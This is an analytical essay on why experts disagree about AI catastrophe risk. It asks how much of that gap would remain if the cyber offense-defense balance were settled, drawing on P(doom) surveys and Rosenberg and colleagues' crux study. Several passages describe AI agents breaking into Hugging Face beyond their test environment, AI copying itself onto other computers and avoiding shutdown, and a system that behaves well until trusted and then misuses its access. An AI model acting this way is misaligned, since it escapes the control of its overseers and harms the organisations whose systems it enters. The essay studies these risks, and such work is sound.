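# AI risk disagreements that would remain if the cyber offense-defense balance were settled

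## The two sides, their estimates and the cyber question

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe for humanity, with estimates ranging from near zero to near certainty. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are on opposite sides. Researchers also disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in computer security, since it can find software weaknesses for attackers to exploit and for defenders to repair. Many people treat this dispute as part of the larger one, because an attacker with a capable enough AI might do very large-scale damage. How much of the disagreement about catastrophe would remain if everyone agreed about computer security?

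### The range of estimates

"P(doom)", short for probability of doom, is a person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) puts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, at one end of the range with 99%, and LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at the other with effectively zero. Field took both figures from posts on X, LeCun's from 2023 and Yampolskiy's from 2024. The two men's views have not moved closer since. Yampolskiy now gives 99.9% for extinction within the next century, arguing that no AI system in use has ever been completely reliable (IBTimes UK, *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns*, 2026). LeCun said the same month that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather'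 Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

Most estimates from well-known people fall between these two. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned to raise the alarm. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post, in which Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) cites BBC reporting that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)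 lists other estimates: 10% to 20% for extinction from Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the chance that things go "really, really badly", which he gave in 2025.

Organized forecasting has produced lower numbers. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an average of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds, gave 0.38%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the two groups hardly converged after long debate. A newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, uses AI systems to make the forecasts. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Published estimates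 do not all cover the same event or deadline, so part of the spread comes from differing definitions.

Harford doubts that such numbers are worth much. The usual way to hold forecasters to account is to tie the prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work when the prediction is that everyone will die. Hinton called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable", but said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. That is a good reason not to treat any single figure as a measurement, or to make much of the difference between 10% and 15%. But someone at 1% and someone at 99% still expect different things to happen, even if neither could defend the exact number well.

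Here, an optimist is someone with a low estimate of the risk, and a pessimist is someone with a high one. The labels refer only to the estimate, not to whether the person thinks the risk deserves attention. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. About 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Since these percentages add up to 120, at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both.

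Field also found that the answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster think of AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that its users can switch off if it misbehaves. People in the other think of it as an uncontrollable agent that will come to protect itself and seek control whether or not anybody designed it to. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and academics averaged 2.93. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship program that supported the survey. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not respond.

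Field's explanation is that optimists may not know the safety literature, but the evidence for this is thin. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid shutdown) were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. None of the survey's nine statements concerned computer security, so we can't tell from it whether views about cyberattacks divide the same way.

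### Catastrophes, cruxes and conditional estimates

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a forecasting study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues with 22 participants, defines such a collapse as one in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or world population stays below one million, for at least a million continuous years, beginning before 2100. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not meet this standard if the survivors rebuilt.

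A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. The same question can be a crux for a pessimist but not for an optimist, and a question can matter a great deal for other reasons, such as money or national security, without being anyone's crux about existential catastrophe.

To find out whether a question is a crux for someone, one asks for conditional estimates. A conditional estimate is the probability that a person gives to an outcome on the supposition that something else is true. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will leave cyber attackers ahead and a 60% chance that it will leave defenders ahead. Supposing that attackers come out ahead, she puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 15%. Supposing that defenders do, she puts it at 5%. Her overall estimate has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each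 case is:

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 6% + 3% = 9%

If she then learns that defenders will have the advantage, her estimate should fall from 9% to 5%, and if she learns the opposite, it should rise to 15%. The cyber question is therefore a crux for her. If she had answered 9% in both cases, it would not have been a crux, even if she followed news about hacking closely.

Real forecasters have answered questions of this form, though about the speed of AI progress and a lesser disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress is slow and AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. The median estimate rose to 10% if progress is rapid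 and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

People also make conditional claims without numbers. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, as Axios reported. Someone could accept that claim and still be an optimist, by believing that developers will get alignment right first or will not build superintelligence at all. A bare P(doom) is so hard to argue with because it combines several conditional judgments into one figure, and two people who disagree about the figure may disagree about only one or two of the judgments.

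### The cyber offense-defense balance

The cyber offense-defense balance is the question of whether attackers or defenders of computer systems come out ahead for comparable effort. The idea comes from the study of war, where a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs about three times the defender's forces. Many analysts believe that attackers have the advantage on computer networks, but there has never been a consensus. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine standard arguments for each side. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose the target and the moment, while defenders design the network, can monitor everything that happens on it, and can prepare to recover from successful attacks. Lohn considered how better AI would change each argument and concluded that the field is too varied for a single verdict. AI may help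 a criminal gang attack a small hospital while also helping a large bank defend itself against the same gang. Treating the balance as settled is therefore a strong assumption, because it means that everyone knows and agrees how cyber attack and defense turn out, whichever way that is.

There are several reasons to expect the answer to the cyber question to bear on AI risk. AI operates most naturally in software, so its effects there may come early and be large. Lohn notes that cyberattacks are usually less destructive in themselves than nuclear war or an engineered disease, but can in principle cause disasters in almost every other domain. Expert panels also rate the danger as high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and forecasters most often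 named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the sources. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to judge 24 kinds of risk. Even assuming that society takes pragmatic precautions, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks above 10%.

These results support a narrower claim than they may seem to. Saeri and colleagues put weapons and cyberattacks in one category, and their experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% likelihood of catastrophic harm, so cyber does not stand far above the rest. An event that kills 50 people is also far less severe than human extinction. So are the cybercrime losses in the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, which are large but of a kind that societies absorb. Losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert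 expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

Computer security also matters to pessimists for a reason that has little to do with criminals. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control would need somewhere to run, and it might break into other people's computers to do so. Something resembling the first step happened in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. LeCun does not deny this, but it did not change his estimate. He told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked, that the closed test environments meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are entirely preventable. A pessimist can see the same break-in as a system getting past the people responsible for it, so agreeing about what happened did not lead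 the two sides to agree about the risk.

### What else divides optimists and pessimists

Four other disagreements could keep the estimates apart even with the cyber balance settled.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build capable AI that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Pessimists expect today's methods to fail once AI systems become more capable than the people who check their work, while optimists expect the methods to improve along with the systems.

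Biological uplift is the extra ability AI gives to people who want to cause harm with biological agents. The dispute is over whether a lack of expert knowledge, which AI can supply, has held such people back, or whether a lack of practical laboratory skill and access to materials would stop them anyway.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. There may be plenty of time to discover and correct a mistake if this takes decades, but none if it takes months.

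Institutional reliability is how likely companies, governments and international bodies are to notice a danger and act in time. Optimists expect early accidents to provoke a strong response, while pessimists expect competition between firms and between countries to outweigh caution.

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both learn whether cyber attackers or defenders end up with the advantage, and each revises their estimate of existential catastrophe. Their new estimates may be no closer than the old ones. If defenders have the advantage, the pessimist's estimate might fall while the optimist's barely changes, which would narrow the gap, but if attackers have it, the pessimist's estimate might rise more than the optimist's and widen the gap. How much closer should we expect the two estimates to be, and how much of the remaining gap comes from alignment, biology, takeoff and institutions?

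## Fixing the cyber outcome: what it removes and what it leaves

A forecaster who hears that "defenders won" needs to know what that means before she can revise her estimate of existential risk. Lohn lists several things that people mean by the offense-defense balance, including how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, how far a weak country can threaten a strong one, and how likely rivals are to attack at all. One measure can favor attackers while another favors defenders, since an attack may cost little and do little harm. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. The most important question for estimating the risk of existential catastrophe is whether attackers can take control of systems whose loss could contribute to one.

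### Stating the supposition

A usable version might read, "From 2030 to 2100, when both sides have AI of similar ability, attackers generally fail to take control of systems that their owners are seriously trying to protect, and everyone knows this." Replacing "fail" with "succeed" gives the opposite supposition. The exact dates are arbitrary, but the supposition needs dates because a forecaster who expects the danger in the 2030s would not be much reassured by a defensive advantage that arrived in 2060.

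The condition that both sides have AI of similar ability matters more. Many pessimists fear an AI far more capable than anything its opponents have. If we supposed that defenders could hold out even against such an AI, we would assume away much of their worry and make computer security look more important to the disagreement than it is. The supposition therefore doesn't cover an attacker with vastly better AI than any defender, and how likely one is to appear depends largely on takeoff speed.

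The supposition should also leave open why one side wins. Defenders might win because they have trustworthy AI guarding every network, but people who could build such AI would already have solved part of the alignment problem. Defenders might also win because software is written better and repaired faster, and we would learn much less about alignment from that.

### Three outcomes, and for whom they hold

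If defenders win, organizations that take security seriously can keep out even well-funded attackers, or recover so quickly that a break-in achieves little. If attackers win, even those organizations can do neither. In a lasting stalemate, neither side stays ahead for long. Each new AI model exposes weaknesses, defenders repair them, and the next model exposes more. Break-ins remain common and costly, but attackers can't count on reaching any particular target.

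All three definitions concern organizations that try to defend themselves, and many don't. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) distinguish "leading-edge" from "trailing-edge" organizations. Leading-edge organizations, such as large technology firms, spend heavily on security and can change their defenses quickly. Trailing-edge ones rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

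Murphy and Stone also draw on a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. An attacker needs only one weakness, which is easy to find if the defender has hardly looked. But a fixed system has a finite number of weaknesses, so a defender who looks hard enough could in principle find them all. If AI makes the search much easier for everyone, it should eventually help firms that search their own systems, but not firms that never do. Real systems change, though, and new features and even repairs can introduce weaknesses, which is one way a stalemate could last.

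Trailing-edge organizations have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. When attackers did reach them, the damage was often avoidable. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, though Microsoft had released an update two months earlier that would have stopped it. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make each attack cheaper, so that many firms will no longer escape notice. They argue that these firms will face additional risk whichever side AI helps more, and that the question is how much.

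Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI favors defense, but also that small organizations without the money for advanced defenses will suffer most from AI-assisted attacks. An overall advantage for defenders would therefore probably protect well-funded organizations but leave poorer ones exposed, at least until they invested more. How much this matters for catastrophic risk depends on who holds the dangerous systems. Militaries and AI developers can afford the most advanced defenses, while many hospitals and water companies can't.

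### Where cyber enters the routes to catastrophe

Cyberattacks could raise the risk of catastrophe directly, by causing disasters, or indirectly, by making other kinds of catastrophe more likely, such as those from misalignment or biological misuse.

Settling the cyber balance would most directly affect the risk of attacks on infrastructure. If defenders win, the best-run power companies and banks would be safe, but many smaller targets would remain vulnerable. Lohn notes that state and local bodies manage much of the critical infrastructure in the United States, and that its systems are so varied and numerous that defending them all well is difficult. AI errors would also remain, since a power station's software can fail without an attack.

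If the balance favors attackers, serious disruption becomes much more common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Such attacks could kill many people, but it is hard to see how they would meet Rosenberg and colleagues' standard for an existential catastrophe, which is a lasting fall of about 99% in world output or the death of nearly everyone. WannaCry's losses were less than 0.01% of a year's world output. The direct effect of such attacks should therefore account for little of most people's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, though it could account for much of their estimates of the risk of lesser disasters.

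The cyber outcome has an indirect effect through the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, who were concerned that many leading AI companies protected their weights more like a startup or a university than like an organization guarding nationally sensitive technology. If attackers win, no developer can keep its best model from a determined government or criminal group, and the thieves can adapt it for their own purposes. One company's caution would then protect the world less, because somebody less cautious would soon have the same model.

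If defenders win, outsiders can't steal a model's weights over a network, but an employee still might, and some developers release theirs for anyone to download. The Decoder reports that these open-weight models now match the cyber performance the best closed models had four months earlier. While the lag is that short, stealing a closed model puts the thief only a few months ahead, at least in cyber abilities. Preventing theft would matter more if the lag grew or if governments restricted open release.

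An AI system might also copy itself onto other computers without permission. If attackers have the advantage, it could do this almost anywhere, and its developers might never be sure that they had shut down every copy. Well-protected data centers would be closed to it if defenders have the advantage, but the computers of organizations that lag in security might not be. The experts at the July 2025 meeting cited the Morris worm of 1988, a simple program that spread out of control, as a sign that a program can spread this way with only a little autonomy. Today's models have already reached real companies' systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means.

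A misaligned system may not need to break in anywhere. Companies give AI agents access to their code, email and accounts to make them more useful. A system that behaved well until people trusted it would therefore have much of the access it needed, and ordinary security is far less effective against a system its owner has given access than against an intruder. A pessimist who worries mainly about this might lower her estimate of AI risk only slightly on learning that cyber defense has the advantage. Someone whose scenario depends on an AI escaping and hiding on other people's machines should lower theirs more.

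Interference with military or laboratory systems is more speculative. Scholars of war argue that rivals have more reason to strike when technology favors attack than when it favors defense. If the cyber balance favors attackers, a government that can't trust its warning or command systems has more reason to act early in a crisis, and laboratories that work with dangerous diseases can't be confident that their data and safety controls are secure. If the balance favors defenders, these dangers shrink, but the other causes of wars and epidemics remain. Maschmeyer expects stronger defenses to make cyber conflict between states less intense overall, but thinks some states might respond by gambling on a single dramatic strike, which would raise the risk of unintended escalation.

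### Two errors in working out the effect

Most of what cyber contributes to existential risk is indirect, and this makes it easy to miscalculate what settling the cyber question would do.

A pessimist who learns that attackers win should raise her risk estimate to account for worse cyberattacks, but she should also reconsider the rest of it, because a world in which everyone knows that attackers win would differ in other ways too. Governments might restrict the most capable models, and developers who knew they couldn't protect their weights might hesitate to train the most dangerous systems. The outcome would also be evidence about other questions. If attackers won because AI improved faster than she expected, she should revise her view of takeoff speed as well. It would be mildly good news about alignment if defenders won because AI proved reliable enough to run their networks.

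A conditional estimate should include all of these changes, because it is what the forecaster would believe after learning the answer. A minister deciding whether to pay for better security needs an estimate of what the spending would cause, so she should leave out any change that comes only from the answer being evidence about something else.

These wider changes can also widen the disagreement. An optimist might lower his estimate of AI risk because he expects a wave of successful attacks to frighten governments into regulating AI properly, while a pessimist might raise hers because she takes the same attacks as proof that institutions can't keep up.

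The other error is to count one effect twice. For example, a group might steal a model and use it to create a pathogen that causes a catastrophe. This scenario could go on a list of cyber risks or a list of biological risks, and a forecaster who gives it a 1% chance and enters it on both will get a total one percentage point too high. She might also subtract it twice if she assumes that cyber defenders win, by deleting the cyber list and then reducing her figure for biology as well.

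A simple remedy is to classify each catastrophe by whatever does the final harm. The pandemic then belongs under biology, and the cyber question counts only for how much it changes the chance of that pandemic. That chance would not fall to zero if defenders won, because the group might get a similar model from an insider or download one.

### Where the real balance stands

None of the three outcomes has clearly arrived. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Lohn works, agreed with him in 2025 that no single answer fits. It thought defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably took over work that now overwhelms defenders, and if they kept up with the faster discovery of weaknesses. But AI also makes networks larger and more complex, and AI components are often vulnerable themselves. Organizations that remove manual controls may find it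 harder to keep operating during an attack.

Maschmeyer made a stronger case for defense in April 2026. He argues that attack depends on deception and defense on detection, and that language models are good at finding patterns in large datasets but poor at producing original and deceptive work. He concludes that AI makes attackers faster without making the best of them more effective. In 2025 a Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80% to 90% of an operation against about 30 targets, and failed against most of them. Another group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but needed more than 1,000 prompts, and hackers without AI had stolen more than 15 times as much a month earlier. Maschmeyer's prediction depends on both sides adopting AI, on defenders fixing weaknesses promptly, and on no fundamentally different kind of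 AI replacing today's language models.

Results the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on December 1, 2026 count against part of this argument. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said they had expected it to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, which supports Murphy and Stone's prediction that attacks will become cheap enough to try on almost anyone.

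Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models also devised new techniques and built some of their own tools. Both are general-purpose language models, so Maschmeyer can't attribute the result to a new kind of AI. This makes it hard to maintain that language models lack the originality for demanding attacks.

The results count less against his claim about detection, because AISI hardly tested it. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI responding to the intrusion. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Unlike most real networks, this one was small and had no old systems, though old systems would probably have made the attack easier.

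Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a company that tests AI models for security risks, found much the same contrast. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A watchful defender may therefore still have an advantage that AISI's test didn't measure.

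The best recent evidence for defense comes from mathematical proof. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to produce machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. A proof rules out a whole class of failures, including ones that a better attacker might find later, so defenders could stop having to find and fix those failures one by one.

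The guarantees are still narrow. They cover 239 entry points used to test the libraries, for inputs below 64 megabytes and within a modeled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Better code also doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the people who use it. Several experts at the July 2025 meeting expected attackers to use deception more as software became harder to exploit.

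Outside the laboratory, security updates increased before attacks did. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing updates at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless thought AI favored attackers, because defenders could not yet use it as freely. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

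So far, attackers are gaining mainly against organizations that neglect basic security, but well-defended organizations also have less reason for confidence than they did before December. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, anyone will be able to download one with GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities by the spring of 2027.

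## Measuring how much a question matters to the disagreement

Settling the cyber balance would affect the disagreement about catastrophe only if people's estimates depended on it. In a study published in March 2024, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking optimists and pessimists about 37 possible cruxes, one of which concerned cyberattacks. They collected the responses between April and May 2023. For the median pair of an optimist and a pessimist, learning the answer to the cyberattack question would have removed none of the disagreement.

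### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It followed the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts failed to persuade each other. The researchers recruited 11 optimists (whom they call "skeptics") and 11 pessimists ("concerned"). Nine of the optimists were superforecasters. The pessimists were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The search for pessimists began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

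Over eight weeks, the median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met one-on-one by video every two weeks. In these meetings, they had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes. By the end, each side could present the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

The estimates hardly changed. The median optimist went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median pessimist from 25% to 20%. Six pessimists lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Participants in this kind of exercise often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial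 collaboration described any change of belief, while 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. Three of those four were reworked versions of questions from the first 33. All but one of the 37 questions concerned events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if the event happened.

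### What an answer is worth to one person

The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own estimate. To calculate it, we need a measure of the distance between a new probability, p, and an old one, q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. It comes from a standard way of scoring forecasts, which takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If p is the right probability, switching from q to p improves her expected score by D.

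Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and C the event that the question asks about. P(U|C) is then her estimate of U if C happens. The value of information (VOI) averages D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Take the imaginary forecaster who put the risk at 9% overall, at 15% if cyber attackers come out ahead (which she thought 40% likely) and at 5% if defenders do. For her, the cyber question is worth

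0.4 × D(0.15, 0.09) + 0.6 × D(0.05, 0.09) = 0.4 × 0.0081 + 0.6 × 0.0050 = 0.0062

This number means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the most that any question could be worth to the same person, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is 9% likely, that maximum is 0.131, so the cyber question is worth 4.7% of it. That percentage is typical of a good question, though it may look low given that one answer would leave her estimate three times as high as the other would. When the researchers took each participant's most informative question, the median score was 5.29% of the maximum for pessimists and 9.53% for optimists.

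### What an answer is worth to two people

The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to shrink, or widen, the disagreement between two people. If their estimates are a and b, the disagreement is the distance measured in both directions:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

The value of discrimination (VOD) is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

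VOD = G now − [p × G if C happens + (1 − p) × G if it doesn't]

A positive result means the two should end up closer together, and a negative result means they should end up further apart. Here p is a compromise between their two probabilities for C, calculated by multiplying their odds, taking the square root and converting the result back into a probability.

The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The study had 121 possible pairs of one optimist and one pessimist. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair for this question, using the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

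| | Blake (optimist) | Yael (pessimist) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael 31.5%, which gives a compromise of 22.17%. Putting the estimates into the formula gives

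0.4928 − (0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010) = 0.026

which is 5.35% of their present disagreement. The researchers describe this as a fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but that takes a percentage from the logarithmic scale and applies it to a gap in points. Averaging the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7, so the best question in the study should bring this pair about one point closer.

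Yael has no reason to expect the gap to narrow even that much. When her two conditional estimates are weighted by her own 31.5% probability that evaluators will find the abilities, they average 22.9%, which is her current estimate, and Blake's estimate barely changes. The gap narrows only because the calculation uses a lower probability than hers. Blake doubts that evaluators will find the abilities, and if he is right, Yael is more likely to get the reassuring answer than she thinks.

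More generally, if two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, learning the answer can't be expected to reduce the gap between them in percentage points, however much they both care about it. One answer may bring them closer, but the other will push them apart by at least as much, once each change is weighted by its probability. Learning the answer typically narrows the gap when the pessimist expects alarming news and the optimist doesn't. So settling the cyber question can be expected to narrow the gap only if somebody's estimate depends on the answer and the two sides disagree about what it will be.

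### The score for cyberattacks

For the study's cyber question to resolve as "yes", "at least 50% of the top 10 most expensive cyberattacks before 2030" had to "rely on the use of Artificial Intelligence", and a breach from outside had to have "caused the death or injury of at least one hundred people" by then.

The median pessimist gave the event a 20% chance and put the probability of existential catastrophe at 21% whether or not it happened. The median optimist gave the event a 10% chance and put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The value of discrimination for this median pair was zero.

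The value of information was just as low, at zero for the median optimist and 0.0000034 for the median pessimist. The pessimists' figure put the question 30th out of 37, and the seven below it scored exactly zero. When the researchers recalculated the scores using each group's conditional estimates with the other group's probability for the event, the cyber question stayed 30th for pessimists and at zero for optimists. So it scored low because most participants didn't think they would learn much about the end of humanity from such attacks, not because one side thought the attacks too unlikely to matter.

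The table compares the cyber question with others on alignment, lethal technology, growth and policy. Its figures are medians among the people who answered each question, so numbers in the same row may come from different people. A negative figure in the last column means the answer is expected to add to the disagreement.

| Question | Chance of "yes" (pessimist / optimist) | Pessimist's risk estimate (if yes / if no) | Optimist's risk estimate (if yes / if no) | Disagreement removed |
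|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.78% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 5.35% |
| The computing power needed for top performance falls 100-fold in a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.06% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 1.43% |
| US adopts at least 5 of 12 AI policies (one-hour forecast) | 36% / 50% | 18% / 27.77% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 0.05% |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | 20% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 0.00% |
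| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.82% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −1.95% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 19.75% | 0.50% / 0.10% | −5.34% |
| US adopts at least 4 of 12 AI policies (ten-minute forecast) | 65% / 15% | 20% / 22.86% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −7.10% |
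| Alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.39% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −10.33% |

The question about lethal technology also scored zero, but it mattered a good deal to the optimists. The question was whether a panel of top superforecasters would say by 2030 that a technology capable of causing human extinction was at least 90% likely to exist by 2100. Many optimists rested their case on how hard it is to kill everyone, and this was the optimists' second most informative question about events by 2030. The median pessimist stayed at 25% whether the answer was yes or no. Neither side's median moved much on the question about cyberattacks.

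### Why some answers would widen the gap

The most divisive question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of existential risk had halved. Riley, a pessimist whose risk estimate was 30%, would drop to 15% if the answer was yes and rise to 33.8% if it was no. Claire, an optimist at 0.0000001%, would not change that estimate either way. Riley gave a yes a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%. A compromise between those forecasts makes a no very likely, so the expected gap between their risk estimates grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

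A question about US policy was also expected to widen the disagreement. The short version asked whether the United States would be implementing at least four of twelve ideas for AI policy that Luke Muehlhauser had proposed. Every pessimist who answered would have been less worried if so, and most thought it would happen, but most optimists thought it wouldn't. If the optimists are right, the pessimists will become more worried, while the optimists' views will stay the same. In the one-hour version, which required five policies instead of four, the median optimist thought adoption more likely than the median pessimist did, and the question was no longer expected to widen the disagreement.

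The growth question was the most informative for pessimists, at 8.93% of the maximum, but they disagreed about what growth would mean. Five of the eleven thought a year of such growth would make catastrophe more likely. Vincent, for example, would have put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't. The other six would have been less worried, and one of them, Stella, reasoned that humanity would by then have learned to control very powerful AI. Optimists gave such growth only a 2% chance. If they are right, the growth probably won't happen, and those six pessimists will become more worried and move further from the optimists, which is probably why the median pair diverges.

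A settled cyber balance could widen the gap in the same way, if pessimists were counting on strong defenses and attackers won.

### How much weight the cyber result can bear

The cyber question is a poor stand-in for the balance between attack and defense. If nearly all hackers come to use AI, the ten most expensive attacks will probably rely on it even if defenders stop almost all the others. Attackers who could get into any system might quietly steal model weights without injuring anyone. Neither a "yes" nor a "no" therefore shows which side has won. The question also stopped at 2030, and a forecaster should learn considerably more from knowing the balance through 2100.

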